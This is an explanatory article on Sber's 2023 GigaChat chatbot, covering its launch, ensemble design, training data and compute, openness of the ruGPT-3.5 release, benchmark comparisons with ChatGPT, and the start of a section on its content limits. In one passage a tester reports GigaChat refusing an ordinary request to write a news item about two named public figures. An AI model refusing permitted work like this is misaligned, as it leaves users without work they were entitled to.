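# The 2023 launch of Sber's GigaChat large language model

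## What Sber launched and how access widened during 2023

GigaChat is a Russian chatbot, a program that answers typed requests in ordinary language. Sber, the country's largest bank, announced it on 24 April 2023 as a domestic rival to ChatGPT, the chatbot from the American company OpenAI. At first only invited testers could use it. Sber opened it to the public on 5 September. The bank has kept the name for every later generation, up to GigaChat 4 in November 2026, so statements about "GigaChat" from different years may refer to very different systems.

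### From language model to chatbot

A chatbot like GigaChat runs on a large language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next word or part of a word is. Given "The capital of Russia is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Moscow". To write, the model picks a likely continuation, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, numbers that start out more or less random. During training, an algorithm works through a very large body of text and adjusts the parameters a little at a time to raise the probability of the word or part of a word that really came next. The final values are called the model's weights, and anyone who has them and a powerful enough computer can run the model without its maker's involvement.

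This training produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. If a user types a question, a base model may add more questions, because lists of questions are common in the text it learned from. Developers turn it into a chatbot by fine-tuning it, which means training it further, for a much shorter time, on chosen examples, typically instructions with good answers. *Accessible Russian large language models* (Kosenko, Kuratov and Zharikova, 2023) described an approach to fine-tuning Russian models to follow instructions across different subjects.

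Sber's base model was ruGPT-3.5, which has 13 billion parameters. It was used to train the first version of GigaChat, according to *ruGPT-3.5 13B*, the model's entry in the Russian-language benchmark suite MERA. Stored at two bytes per parameter, as is common, the model's weights would take up about 26 gigabytes.

### Sber and its reasons

Sber is the brand name of Sberbank and of the technology businesses around it. The Russian state owns half the bank plus one share, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia's Sberbank posts record $17bn RAS profit in 2023*. Anton Siluanov, Russia's finance minister, chairs the supervisory board. Herman Gref, who has run the bank since 2007, was economy minister during Vladimir Putin's first two terms as president. Sberbank's *Annual Report* for 2023 lists 108.5 million retail clients and 3.2 million corporate ones, so most Russians have some dealings with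 the bank.

Sber dropped the word "bank" from its logo in 2020 and invested in cloud services and driverless cars, aiming to become Russia's biggest technology company, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Russia's biggest bank unveils GigaChat, another rival to ChatGPT*. On launch day, Kudryavtsev, writing for the news agency AFP, called Sber both a "leading Russian technology company" and a "state company".

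ChatGPT became the new target of this ambition. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, and it had 100 million monthly users within two months. Users in Russia were barred from the service from the start, according to Tech Wire Asia. A Russian company that built a passable equivalent would therefore not have to compete with ChatGPT on equal terms at home. Gateway House, an Indian foreign-policy institute, also links GigaChat's arrival to the absence of ChatGPT and the withdrawal of Western cloud services.

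Sanctions were the other pressure. The bank had invested heavily in technology to reduce Russia's reliance on imports, and Marrow wrote in the Reuters report *Russia's Sberbank releases ChatGPT rival GigaChat* that this became critically important once Western countries cut exports to Russia over the war in Ukraine. Sber's net profit fell by nearly 80% in 2022, after it lost access to the SWIFT payments network and left the European market, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Sberbank Launches Own Version of ChatGPT* (2023). Its 2023 net profit, about 1.5 trillion roubles, was its highest ever, so it seems unlikely that a lack of funds held the project back for long, though foreign technology remained hard to get.

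The extent to which import replacement explains GigaChat in particular is less certain. In his letter to shareholders for 2023, Gref wrote of "replacing foreign software with our own solutions", but his examples were a personnel platform, a video-conferencing service and other business software. A little later in the letter, he presented GigaChat as Sber's entry in a worldwide race among technology companies. Both motives probably encouraged Sber to develop the model.

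Sber's first deputy chief executive, Alexander Vedyakhin, predicted a financial effect of at least ten billion roubles (then about $113 million) from business use of GigaChat, according to *Sber expects financial effect from GigaChat network use*, a report of 20 November 2023 by the state news agency TASS. He did not say over what period. Sber put its total gain from AI in 2023 at 350 billion roubles. If the two figures are comparable, most of that gain must have come from older uses of AI, such as automated lending decisions.

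### The announcement of 24 April 2023

Sber promised one assistant for several jobs. In a statement quoted by Kudryavtsev, the company said GigaChat could "have a conversation, write messages, respond to factual questions". It could also write computer code and make pictures from descriptions. According to Sharma, in *Russia's Sberbank launches GigaChat to rival Microsoft's ChatGPT and Google's Bard*, a user could do all this "within a single context". This meant a user could ask for a text and then for a picture in the same conversation.

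Sber called the system multimodal for this reason, using the term for a system that handles more than one kind of material. However, the functions it listed all began with text, and none involved interpreting a user's picture. GigaChat made images using Kandinsky, a separate Sber model that turns text into pictures. The Moscow Times named image generation as one of two advantages attributed to GigaChat over ChatGPT, which could not make pictures at the time. The other was a better command of Russian.

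Sber's smart-device maker SberDevices, founded in 2019, and its Sber AI team built the system with support from the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (AIRI) in Moscow. Sber called the set of models they assembled NeONKA. Gref called the result a "breakthrough for the whole universe of Russian technologies". He said students could use it and researchers could rely on it for serious scientific work, and he contrasted its "open architecture" with the closed systems of foreign companies. The statement also mentioned measures to keep the chatbot within an AI code of ethics.

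Sber gave these descriptions when almost nobody outside the company could try the product, and some of the first coverage repeated them with little comment. Kudryavtsev, for instance, described the chatbot as a first for Russia. But Tech Wire Asia reported that Sistemma, a smaller Russian data-processing firm, had announced SistemmaGPT on 26 March and offered it to businesses for testing within days. SistemmaGPT was a tool for companies and government bodies. Gref later made the narrower claim that Sber was first in Russia with a multimodal network, which is easier to defend because Sistemma was still working on image processing.

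The statement also contained a plan for reaching ordinary households. Sber was already building NeONKA into many of its products, and its virtual assistant Salute was to be among the first to receive all the new abilities, according to www1.ru (2023), a Russian technology news site. People would then be able to use GigaChat without seeking out a new website. Gref wrote in the annual report for 2023 that GigaChat was available on all of Sber's smart devices, but he did not say whether the assistant could do everything on the April list.

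### From invitation to open access

Sber first released GigaChat in a closed beta, open only to invited users, which lasted more than four months. People signed up to test it through a closed Telegram channel, and The Moscow Times described those admitted as a small community. On 17 May, during the beta, the internet company Yandex presented a rival model, YandexGPT, and connected it to its voice assistant, Alice, the same day.

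On 20 July, Sber released ruGPT-3.5, as it had promised in April. The model's Hugging Face page, *ruGPT-3.5-13B* (2023), lists it under the permissive MIT licence. Developers could now download the base model and build on it, but chatting with GigaChat still required an invitation.

Sber opened the service to everyone on 5 September, and by the middle of the month GigaChat also had an official Telegram bot, which offered pictures from Kandinsky as well as text. On 16 September, www1.ru reported that users only had to open the bot and press "Start", without activating it through Sber ID, the login that Sber and its partners share across their websites and apps. This suggests that other ways into GigaChat did require Sber ID. If so, the requirement was a modest hurdle for most Russians, since 75 million people already used that login by Sber's count, but it tied each conversation to an account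 with the bank's group.

According to the same article, access had until then been limited and by invitation. That description fits the beta, but Sber had already declared the service public days before the bot appeared. It may refer only to access through Telegram. The safest reading is that the main service stopped requiring invitations on 5 September, and that by 16 September people could use GigaChat without a Sber account.

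On 23 November, after opening GigaChat to the public, Sber announced an updated version with a new language model at its AI Journey conference. According to TASS's *Sber announces new version of GigaChat service*, Sber's team compared answers from the old and new models and found an improvement of 23% overall and 25% on factual information. The announcement did not explain how the team scored the answers or how many it compared, so the percentages show little beyond Sber's belief that the new model was clearly better.

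The updated GigaChat took the Unified State Exam in social studies, a test that Russian school-leavers sit for university entrance, under the supervision of an expert commission from HSE University in Moscow. HSE University's *Specialists from the HSE Institute of Education Confirm GigaChat's Erudition* reports that the model scored 67 points, against a minimum of 45 for university applicants and a 2023 average of 56.4. A Sber vice president announced the result at the same conference. The score comes from one sitting in one subject and applies to the November model, so it doesn't show how well the earlier model that Gref praised in April would have done.

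On December 15 Sber offered its customers a more powerful version called GigaChat Pro, and on December 20 it announced that GigaChat could compose short pieces of music and songs from a written description. By early 2024 companies could also connect their own software to the model through a programming interface, the kind of business use that Vedyakhin's forecast was about.

### How many people used it

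The most widely circulated user count for GigaChat is 2.5 million by February 2024. It comes from *Russian GigaChat AI Offers Burger King a Recipe for Success*, a promotional item published by Modern Diplomacy on 9 February 2024, which gives no source for the figure. The item covers a publicity exchange in which Sber offered Burger King 100 million loyalty points to put a burger designed with GigaChat on its menus worldwide.

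Gref gave a slightly higher number, 2.6 million, in his letter in Sberbank's report for 2023, which shareholders approved in June 2024. The two figures are close enough that the earlier one may well have come from Sber too, in which case Gref's does not confirm it. Gref did not date his figure, and neither source defines a user, which could mean everyone who had ever opened the chatbot or only those who came back. It is also unclear whether the total includes people who reached GigaChat through a smart speaker.

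By contrast, Sber reported monthly users for its banking app and website, which had 81.9 million at the end of 2023. Even if all 2.6 million GigaChat users were active every month, the chatbot's audience would have been about 3% as large.

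## How the first GigaChat was built and how open it was

Sber built the GigaChat of April 2023 from several neural networks that did different jobs. It called the set NeONKA, short for "NEural Omnimodal Network with Knowledge-Awareness". Some coverage treated NeONKA as a single network. www1.ru, for example, called it a model and described "ru-GPT 3.5, which is part of NeONKA with 13 billion parameters". The wording is ambiguous, but 13 billion is the size of ruGPT-3.5, the text model within NeONKA. Reports of the launch give no total for the whole set.

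The ensemble certainly included ruGPT-3.5, which Sber trained further to write GigaChat's answers, and Kandinsky 2.1, which drew its pictures. The news site Russian Search News described Kandinsky 2.1 as built into the chatbot. Sber's own review of its research, *Nauka v Sbere 2023* (Efimov, Broitman and colleagues, 2023), also says GigaChat could make images because the ensemble included Kandinsky. Another Sber language model, FRED-T5, would have been a natural third member, but its inclusion is unconfirmed. The same review calls FRED-T5 the best in the world at understanding Russian text, based on one benchmark, but presents it as a separate achievement and does not connect it with GigaChat.

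### Following a request through the system

When a user asks for a birthday greeting for a grandmother, for example, the software splits the request into tokens (words or parts of words) and adds them to the end of the conversation so far. The fine-tuned version of ruGPT-3.5 then writes the greeting one token at a time.

ruGPT-3.5 could take account of at most 2,048 tokens at a time, according to prog.world's *Sber opened access to the ruGPT-3.5 model*. That is perhaps a thousand Russian words, shared between the conversation and the answer. If the chatbot kept this limit, the start of a long exchange would have dropped out of its view.

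Suppose the user then asks for a picture of a card to go with the greeting. ruGPT-3.5 produces only text, so some part of the system has to recognise the request and pass a description to Kandinsky 2.1, a diffusion model. Kandinsky starts from an image of random noise and removes the noise in many small steps, guided by the description. The chatbot then shows the picture in the conversation.

Reports of the launch do not explain how GigaChat recognised a request for a picture. A small separate program could have sorted the requests, or the language model could have written a hidden command for Kandinsky. The difference matters for a request such as "a card for her", because a component that sees only the latest message cannot work out who "her" is. Sber promised text and pictures within a single context, which suggests that the system turned the earlier conversation into a description Kandinsky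 could use, but it is not clear how well this worked.

"Knowledge-awareness" is the least explained part of the name. It could refer to retrieval, in which a program finds relevant documents and gives them to the language model along with the question. Sber later built such a system, GigaSearch. Its developer Prokhor Gladkikh presented it at a company conference and showed gains on factual questions, according to prog.world's *GIGA R&D DAY*. There is no evidence that the April 2023 chatbot could look anything up, and the phrase may only have meant that the models had learned facts from their training text.

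### The data and the machines

Sber trained ruGPT-3.5 in two stages. The first used 300 GB of books, scientific articles and publicly available social media posts, according to prog.world. The second added 110 GB of computer code, legal documents and Wikipedia articles (MERA gives 100 GB).

The developers also cleaned the text. They computed a 64-bit hash, a short numerical fingerprint, for each document and kept only documents with a unique hash. If this was an ordinary hash, the step removed exact copies but missed near-copies, since changing one letter gives a different hash. They then compressed each document with zlib and discarded those that shrank the most or the least. Text that shrinks a lot is usually repetitive, such as a menu copied across many web pages, while text that hardly shrinks is often a jumble of characters.

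The first stage took about 45 days on 512 V100 graphics processors from the American company Nvidia, and the second took about 20 days on 200 of Nvidia's newer A100s. MERA uses the word "finetuned" for the second stage, but the result was still a base model. A later entry, MERA's *ruGPT-3.5* (2024), classes it as pretrained only.

ruGPT-3.5 was a big step up for Sber. *A Family of Pretrained Transformer Language Models for Russian* (Zmitrovich, Abramov et al., 2023) describes 13 of the company's earlier models. The largest GPT-style model among them had 760 million parameters and took 16 days to train on 128 V100 GPUs. ruGPT-3.5 had about 17 times as many parameters, and the first stage of its training alone used about 11 times as much GPU time.

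The hardware figures do not fully match Sber's account at the launch. According to Sharma, Sber trained GigaChat on Christofari Neo, its second supercomputer, unveiled in November 2021. But Christofari Neo runs on A100s, while the V100s belong to the original Christofari, from 2019. Sber had also trained earlier ruGPT-3 models on V100s in a "Christofari Cluster", according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. The simplest explanation is that Sber ran the long first stage on the older machine and used Christofari Neo for the second stage and probably for turning the model into a chatbot. If so, Christofari Neo supplied roughly 30% of the computing capacity behind the base model, since an A100 has about two and a half times the peak speed of a V100.

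Sber had announced both supercomputers before Western countries cut technology exports to Russia in 2022. GigaChat therefore depended on American processors, which would have been much harder to buy by the time it launched.

At the end of training, ruGPT-3.5 had a perplexity of about 8.8 on Russian text. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it is given. For each token, one takes the probability that the model assigned to the token that really came next. The formula is:

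perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

where *p* is that probability and lower values are better. A perplexity of 8.8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among 8.8 equally likely tokens. The result depends on the test text and on how the software divides words into tokens. MERA does not specify the test text, so the figure is of little use for comparing ruGPT-3.5 with other models. It also says nothing directly about whether a model answers questions correctly.

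### How much computing the first stage took

A common rule of thumb puts the number of arithmetic operations in training at 6 × parameters × tokens. To predict one token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. With 13 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the estimate is:

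6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.3 × 10²² operations

However, MERA describes a dataset of 300 billion tokens that the model went through three times in full. That would total 900 billion tokens and triple the estimate to 7.0 × 10²².

Ordinary Russian text also cannot fit 300 billion tokens into 300 GB, because each token would have only one byte and a single Cyrillic letter normally takes up two. A more realistic rate comes from Sber's earlier ruGPT-3 models, for which Zmitrovich and colleagues report 450 GB of training text and 80 billion tokens, or about 5.6 bytes per token. This assumes that the 80 billion covers one pass through the text. The paper gives it as the total for all four training passes, but then the average token would be more than 20 bytes long, longer than most Russian words. At 5.6 bytes per token, 300 GB would hold about 53 billion tokens, and three passes would come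 to 160 billion.

The processor time can be used as a check. A V100 can perform at most about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at the reduced precision common in training, so 512 of them could perform at most about 2.5 × 10²³ operations in 45 days. Large training runs often achieve a fifth to a half of the theoretical maximum.

| Reading of the figures | Tokens processed | Operations | Share of the V100s' maximum |
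|---|---|---|---|
| 300 GB at 5.6 bytes per token, three passes | 160 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 5% |
| 300 billion tokens in total | 300 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 9% |
| 300 billion tokens, three passes | 900 billion | 7.0 × 10²² | 28% |

The hardware figures best fit 900 billion tokens, but the size of the dataset suggests 160 billion. The 300 GB may have been the size of the compressed text, which would explain only part of the gap. Or someone may have confused 300 gigabytes with 300 billion tokens, in which case Sber used its processors rather inefficiently. The published figures are not enough to determine which estimate is right, and the highest plausible one is nearly six times the lowest.

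OpenAI's GPT-3, described in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The same rule gives about 3 × 10²³ operations for GPT-3, so the first stage of ruGPT-3.5's training took between 4% and 22% as much computing.

### Turning the base model into a chatbot

Sber brought in experts to help GigaChat carry out instructions correctly, according to Sharma. The Indian exam-preparation site Oliveboard, summarising Sber's announcement, said the company used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, and reinforcement learning with human feedback. The Argentine newspaper El Litoral also mentioned human supervision and feedback, but it too drew on a Sber statement, so its report is not independent confirmation.

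In reinforcement learning with human feedback, people compare several of a chatbot's answers to the same request. Developers usually train a second model on these comparisons to predict which answers people prefer, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. This can teach qualities that are hard to write into an example, such as appropriate length.

Choices at this stage shape much of a chatbot's behaviour, including which questions it declines. But reports of the launch do not mention how many examples Sber used, who wrote them or what instructions the people comparing answers received.

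### How open was it?

At the launch, Gref called GigaChat's architecture open and "unique" in this respect. He said foreign models followed a "Closed AI" course, a dig at OpenAI's name.

When Gref boasted about the model's architecture, he probably meant that outsiders could take the model and build on it. The word literally refers to a model's design, meaning how many layers it has, how large they are and how they connect. That would be an odd thing to boast about, because MERA describes ruGPT-3.5 as a Russian counterpart of GPT-3, whose design OpenAI had already published. Outsiders could not build on the model on the day Gref spoke, because Sber had only promised to release ruGPT-3.5.

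Sber kept that promise in July, and the release is the best evidence for Gref's claim. The MIT licence allows almost any use, including in commercial products. The weights are on Hugging Face in six files totalling about 53 GB, or roughly four bytes per parameter. OpenAI had not released the weights of the models behind ChatGPT.

Other developers used ruGPT-3.5. Kosenko and colleagues included it among the six base models they fine-tuned, and released their results for commercial use. One of the three worked partly at AIRI, the institute that had supported GigaChat, so this was not entirely an outside effort. Hobbyists and independent programmers also used the model. One of them, in prog.world's *Additional training ruGPT-3.5 13B with LoRA*, started from the settings of GigaSaiga, an existing fine-tuned version. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added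 ones, so fine-tuning takes far less computing power. The programmer had found detailed instructions for Meta's LLaMA 2 but nothing similar for ruGPT-3.5, and had to adapt them.

Over the preceding few years, Sber had also released under the MIT licence all 13 models that Zmitrovich and colleagues described, so releasing ruGPT-3.5 continued an existing practice and was not just a gesture for the launch.

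But ruGPT-3.5 was only the base model. Sber did not release the fine-tuned version that answered GigaChat's users, the human examples and comparisons used to train it, or the filters that screened its conversations. The Hugging Face page has the weights and the files needed to run them, but not the training text. A developer who downloaded everything there would still have had to fine-tune the model to get a chatbot. Outsiders also could not inspect how Sber had shaped GigaChat's answers, the part of the system that raised the most political questions.

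According to Efimov and colleagues, Sber let seven academic teams experiment with further training of the models behind GigaChat. This access was useful to the teams, but it depended on Sber's permission, and any company with a closed model can grant the same kind of access.

TASS reported that a November update replaced GigaChat's language model, so even the part that the public could download, the base model, was current for only about four months.

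The word "unique" is the weakest part of Gref's claim. Yandex had released YaLM-100B in June 2022, ten months before GigaChat's launch. It has 100 billion parameters, nearly eight times as many as ruGPT-3.5. Zmitrovich and colleagues, most of whom worked for Sber's own SaluteDevices, called YaLM-100B the largest publicly available Russian language model. Meta had also released models that could handle Russian, including XGLM, one of the six models Kosenko and colleagues used. Gref could have argued that GigaChat was different in kind because YaLM-100B was a base model with no public chatbot built on it, but the model Sber released was also a base model.

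Gref's point about ChatGPT was fair, at least from July onwards, as Sber gave outsiders much more to work with than OpenAI did. But Sber kept the chatbot itself closed, and its release was not the first or the largest of its kind in Russia.

### What became of the design

Later GigaChat models used a mixture-of-experts design. A model like ruGPT-3.5 uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides some of its layers into many smaller networks, called "experts", and a router selects a few of them for each token. The model can therefore have many more parameters than it uses for any one token. The experts are parts of a single model, and developers normally train them together, whereas the NeONKA ensemble joined separate models for text and pictures.

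Sber's GigaChat team described the new design in *GigaChat Family* (2025) and openly released three models, including a base version and versions tuned to follow instructions. Sber kept some of its other models closed. MERA lists a later version of the GigaChat service as proprietary and available only through Sber's API. That version's context of 32,000 tokens was about 16 times as long as ruGPT-3.5's.

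Sber went further in November 2025, when it released the weights of GigaChat Ultra Preview and the smaller GigaChat Lightning, according to *Sber unveils open-source AI suite for Russian language & media* (Hipolito, 2025). GigaChat 3.5 Ultra followed in July 2026. It outperformed Sber's previous flagship at programming, mathematics and conversation in Russian in the company's internal tests, IT Brief UK reported.

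GigaChat 3.5 Ultra has 432 billion parameters and, judging by its full name, uses 28 billion of them for each token. It is therefore about 33 times the size of ruGPT-3.5 but needs only about twice as much computing per token. According to Hugging Face's *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, Sber released the finished model, the base version and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). Developers could now download a GigaChat model ready for conversation, which Sber had not offered in 2023.

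## Whether GigaChat matched ChatGPT in Russian

Sber claimed that GigaChat's Russian was better than ChatGPT's. The limited evidence from 2023 suggests that ChatGPT was a much better chatbot in Russian. It is harder to say whether GigaChat's sentences were more correct, because hardly anyone measured that.

### The case for a Russian model

The idea behind the claim was reasonable. Russian nouns have six cases, and adjectives and past-tense verbs must agree with the noun. A model trained mainly on Russian has far more examples of this to learn from than one trained mainly on English, and it should be less prone to translating English idioms word for word. Tokenizers designed around English also often break a Russian word into many tokens, which slows the model down and leaves less room for the conversation. Sber's developers still make this case in *GigaChat Family*, which describes a new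 tokenizer that handles Cyrillic words more efficiently and presents Russian-first models as a way to reflect the country's language and culture.

GigaChat's other advantage, image generation, was short-lived. OpenAI added the feature for paying ChatGPT users in October 2023, about six months after Sber announced GigaChat. For most of that time, only invited testers could use GigaChat.

Sber does not seem to have published a side-by-side test of GigaChat against ChatGPT in 2023. In such a test, people choose the better of two answers to the same question, ideally without knowing which chatbot wrote which. The comparison that TASS reported in November was between the new and old versions of GigaChat, so it could not show how either compared with ChatGPT.

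### What the early coverage relied on

AFP's *Russia's Sber launches GPTChat rival Gigachat* (2023) drew on a statement on Sber's website and did not mention the quality of GigaChat's Russian. Reuters did mention it, attributing the claim to Sber. International Business Times' *Russia enters AI race with ChatGPT rival called GigaChat* repeated the claim from Reuters. The Moscow Times wrote that GigaChat was "said to excel" at understanding Russian, without saying who said so. www1.ru repeated the claim and added that it was not surprising.

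The reports also worded Sber's claim differently. In the Reuters report, Sber claimed that GigaChat communicated "more intelligently" in Russian, while www1.ru used "more competently". Both are probably translations of the Russian *gramotnee*, which can mean "more grammatically". If so, Sber was making a fairly narrow claim about correct language, and the English version made it sound much broader.

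None of these launch reports describes a test of the chatbot. In September, www1.ru asked GigaChat a single question, "What can you do?", and published a screenshot of the answer.

Reliable accounts from named testers are also scarce for the rest of the year. GigaChat's user numbers don't show whether it matched ChatGPT in quality, since OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia and many users may have chosen GigaChat because it was easier to access.

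### One tester's comparison

The most detailed account is Nikita Maltsev's *Structural and philological features of text generative neural networks* (2024). Between September and December 2023, Maltsev, a postgraduate student who taught journalism at Derzhavin Tambov State University, gave the same tasks to GigaChat, YandexGPT and ChatGPT. He used ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, the older of the two main models OpenAI offered at the time.

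Maltsev tested the three chatbots' spelling by giving each a short news item about payments to university students, in which more than a dozen words were misspelt roughly as they sound. All three corrected every mistake and returned identical text.

ChatGPT did better than GigaChat at writing a news item. Maltsev asked for a report that the airline Aeroflot would name two Boeings after the politician Vladimir Zhirinovsky and the poet Gavriil Derzhavin. ChatGPT produced an article with a headline, an introduction and background, and described both men fairly accurately although the request gave only their names. GigaChat refused to write about them, so Maltsev tried again with invented names. GigaChat then wrote an article, but it was repetitive and included a Moscow–St Petersburg route that was not in the request. It also got the main point backwards, because its first sentence, read literally,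 described a programme to name great people after aircraft.

Maltsev also asked for a camera advertisement. ChatGPT came up with a product name and a slogan, while GigaChat came up with neither. But ChatGPT's text contained a plain error in Russian, *zapechatli* instead of *zapechatley* ("capture"). In the last task, a multiple-choice quiz about AI in journalism, GigaChat wrote five questions but left out the answers Maltsev had asked for. When he asked again, it returned five short paragraphs without choosing among its own options.

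Maltsev found small grammar and spelling errors in the news items from all three chatbots. He did not count them, so his study does not show which chatbot's Russian was more correct. The chatbots differed more clearly in how well they followed instructions. He judged ChatGPT the best of the three and GigaChat suitable only for a few tasks, such as writing summaries and social media advertisements.

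This was Maltsev's judgement alone, based on a handful of requests, and he knew which chatbot had written each answer. His tests also continued after Sber's update of 23 November, and he does not date every answer. He seems to have confused Sber's ruGPT-3.5 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, because he says GigaChat and ChatGPT use the same model. His list of GigaChat's components, which cites Sber's developer site, is more useful. It includes FRED-T5, which was therefore probably part of the ensemble by late 2023.

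### The one scored test of both chatbots

Kosenko and colleagues tested version 1.13.0 of the GigaChat service as well as the models they had fine-tuned. The journal accepted their paper in mid-October 2023, before the November update, so this version belonged to the first generation of GigaChat.

The main test was a Russian version of MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, on subjects including writing, reasoning, mathematics and programming. A program translated the questions from English and a person corrected the translations. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, scored the answers from 1 to 10. GigaChat averaged 4.03 and ChatGPT 8.07. Both did worse on the follow-up questions, with GigaChat averaging 3.53 and ChatGPT 7.45.

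The researchers also fine-tuned several open models on Saiga, an existing Russian collection of instructions, and on a set they had assembled themselves, mostly by translating English examples. For some models they ran a second test, MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | MT-Bench in Russian, tuned on Saiga | MT-Bench in Russian, tuned on the researchers' set | MMLU in Russian, tuned on Saiga |
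|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 13B | 5.04 | 3.64 | 42.6% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 4.19 | 3.51 | 35.9% |
| LLaMA 7B | 3.65 | 3.20 | 30.2% |
| ruGPT-3.5 13B | 3.23 | 2.18 | 26.8% |
| XGLM 4.5B | 2.35 | 2.18 | 24.9% |

Sber's own fine-tuning evidently helped, since GigaChat scored 4.03, higher than ruGPT-3.5 did with either set. But ruGPT-3.5 did worse than all three of Meta's LLaMA models after the same tuning, including two with about half as many parameters. When tuned on Saiga, one of those two, LLaMA 2 7B, scored slightly higher than the finished GigaChat.

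This counts against the argument that a model trained mainly on Russian should be better at Russian. Kosenko and colleagues count only 26 billion Russian tokens among the two trillion used to train LLaMA 2, a little over 1%. Much of what a model learns from English text, such as facts and ways of solving problems, seems to carry over into other languages. LLaMA 2 also had far more training text in total. Even the highest estimate for the first stage of ruGPT-3.5's training, 900 billion tokens, is less than half as much.

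The exact scores are uncertain because GPT-4 may have favoured answers that resembled its own. This would help ChatGPT, as well as the models tuned on Saiga, a collection that OpenAI's models had largely generated. Such a bias could easily explain the small gap between GigaChat and LLaMA 2 7B, but probably not the four-point gap between GigaChat and ChatGPT. The averages also combine writing with mathematics and programming, so GigaChat may have come closer to ChatGPT on writing alone, the part of the test most relevant to Sber's claim.

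### What the base model's scores mean

ruGPT-3.5 did very badly on MERA, the Russian benchmark suite. MERA lists its score on ruMMLU, a Russian set of multiple-choice questions based on MMLU, as 0.246, meaning that it chose the right answer 24.6% of the time. With four options, the expected score from guessing is 0.25. The test had 961 questions, so the typical random variation in a guesser's score is about:

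√(0.25 × 0.75 / 961) ≈ 0.014

ruGPT-3.5's score is well within that range, and the result is indistinguishable from guessing. Fenogenova, Chervyakov and colleagues (2024), in *MERA*, report the same pattern across the suite. ruGPT-3.5's total score was 20.8 out of 100, compared with 20.5 for random answers and 88.7 for people. Most of these researchers worked for Sber's SaluteDevices, so they had little reason to make the model look bad.

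These scores understate what a chatbot built on ruGPT-3.5 could do. A base model might correctly continue "The capital of Russia is" with "Moscow" but fail a multiple-choice question about the same fact, because it has not learned to answer with the letter of the correct option. Fine-tuning can teach it to do this using knowledge it already has.

But MERA's method reduces this handicap. In ruMMLU, the software shows the model five worked examples and then checks which of the permitted answers it assigns the highest probability, so the model does not have to write a well-formed reply. Other base models did much better under the same conditions. Meta's Llama 2 13B, the same size as ruGPT-3.5, scored 56.3% on ruMMLU, and OpenAI's davinci-002 scored 61.3%. On simple arithmetic, ruGPT-3.5 got 2.9% right and Llama 2 13B got 91.1%. The fine-tuned versions of ruGPT-3.5 that Kosenko and colleagues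 tested also stayed close to 25% on multiple-choice questions, though Sber's more extensive tuning may have achieved more.

MERA does include tasks from the state school-leaving exam in Russian. ruGPT-3.5 earned 2.5% of the available marks on them, the highest score of the 19 models tested. But random answers earned 6.4%, so its narrow lead over the foreign models doesn't support Sber's claim.

The suite can't show which model writes better prose either. Fenogenova and colleagues left out most free writing because they could not score it reliably by computer. They consider side-by-side comparison by people the most reliable way to judge it, but Sber never provided such a comparison of GigaChat and ChatGPT.

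### The school-leaving exam

The updated GigaChat that took the social studies exam in November 2023 had 29 billion parameters, more than twice as many as ruGPT-3.5.

The questions came from the Federal Institute of Pedagogical Measurements, the state body that prepares the exam, which had posted tasks for 2024 on its website. HSE University said the team running the experiment had made sure these tasks were not part of the model's pre-training. An independent expert from the university marked the answers, and a commission from its Institute of Education then checked them. Evgeniy Terentev, the institute's director, said his experts had worked independently of Sber's engineers and marked GigaChat's answers as they would any school-leaver's.

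This was a more careful test than Sber's internal comparisons, and it suggests that the new model could write acceptable answers to open questions as well as choose from a list. But the university did not report a ChatGPT score on the same test, so the result does not show that GigaChat had matched ChatGPT. Denis Filippov, the Sber vice president who announced the result, said it proved that users who asked a factual question would get "an accurate answer" or help with a complex topic. The result does not prove this, because a score of 67 out of 100, though above the average for school-leavers, still meant many wrong or incomplete answers.

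### Later results

*GigaChat Family*, a later paper by the GigaChat team, says that the earlier model, ruGPT-3.5, showed "subpar performance" on benchmarks such as MERA, and gives this as a reason for building new Russian models from scratch.

Those later models did much better. MERA's *GigaChat-Pro* (2024) records a ruMMLU score of 0.816 in July 2024, though the improvement over ruGPT-3.5 came partly from fine-tuning. According to a January 2025 opinion piece in The Moscow Times (2025), there was still little sign that any non-American model could deliver what Vladimir Putin expected of AI, "even in Russian". Figures in *GigaChat Family* from a few months later suggest that this judgment was becoming too harsh. GigaChat 2 MAX scored 58.1% on MERA's exam tasks in Russian, against 45.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. It also led GPT-4o in the overall score, 67.0 to 64.2, but was slightly behind Claude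 3.7 Sonnet, from the American company Anthropic.

GigaChat 3.5 Ultra was released in July 2026, and its developers published their own test results on Hugging Face. It averaged 60.1 across 15 tests, about level with the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 at 61.0. It also scored 62.9 and 69.5 in two Russian-language comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was almost a year old by then. These scores appear to be win rates. If they are, Sber has figures to support a claim that GigaChat is better than GPT-5 in Russian.

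## What GigaChat would not say, and the dispute over why

Like most public chatbots, GigaChat declined some requests. Sber presented these limits as ethical safeguards. Nationalist politicians complained that Russian AI tools gave answers that insulted the country or avoided questions that deserved a patriotic answer. Independent journalists and researchers saw the limits as an extension of state censorship. Very little of the evidence concerns the 2023 chatbot, and most of it is about other Sber products or later versions of GigaChat.

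### The code that Sber cited

In the launch statement that Sharma quoted, Sber said GigaChat had "a number of solutions" to prevent uses that went against "the AI code of ethics", but did not describe them. The code was almost certainly the one that AI Alliance Russia, an association of large companies, adopted on 26 October 2021. Sber signed it that day, along with Yandex, the telecoms company MTS, the social media company VK, Gazprom Neft and the Russian Direct Investment Fund, according to the alliance's notice. HSE University reported that the alliance had developed the text with the government's Analytical Center. By 2025 more than 900 organisations had signed, according to Global Digital Forum's *From Principles to Practice*.

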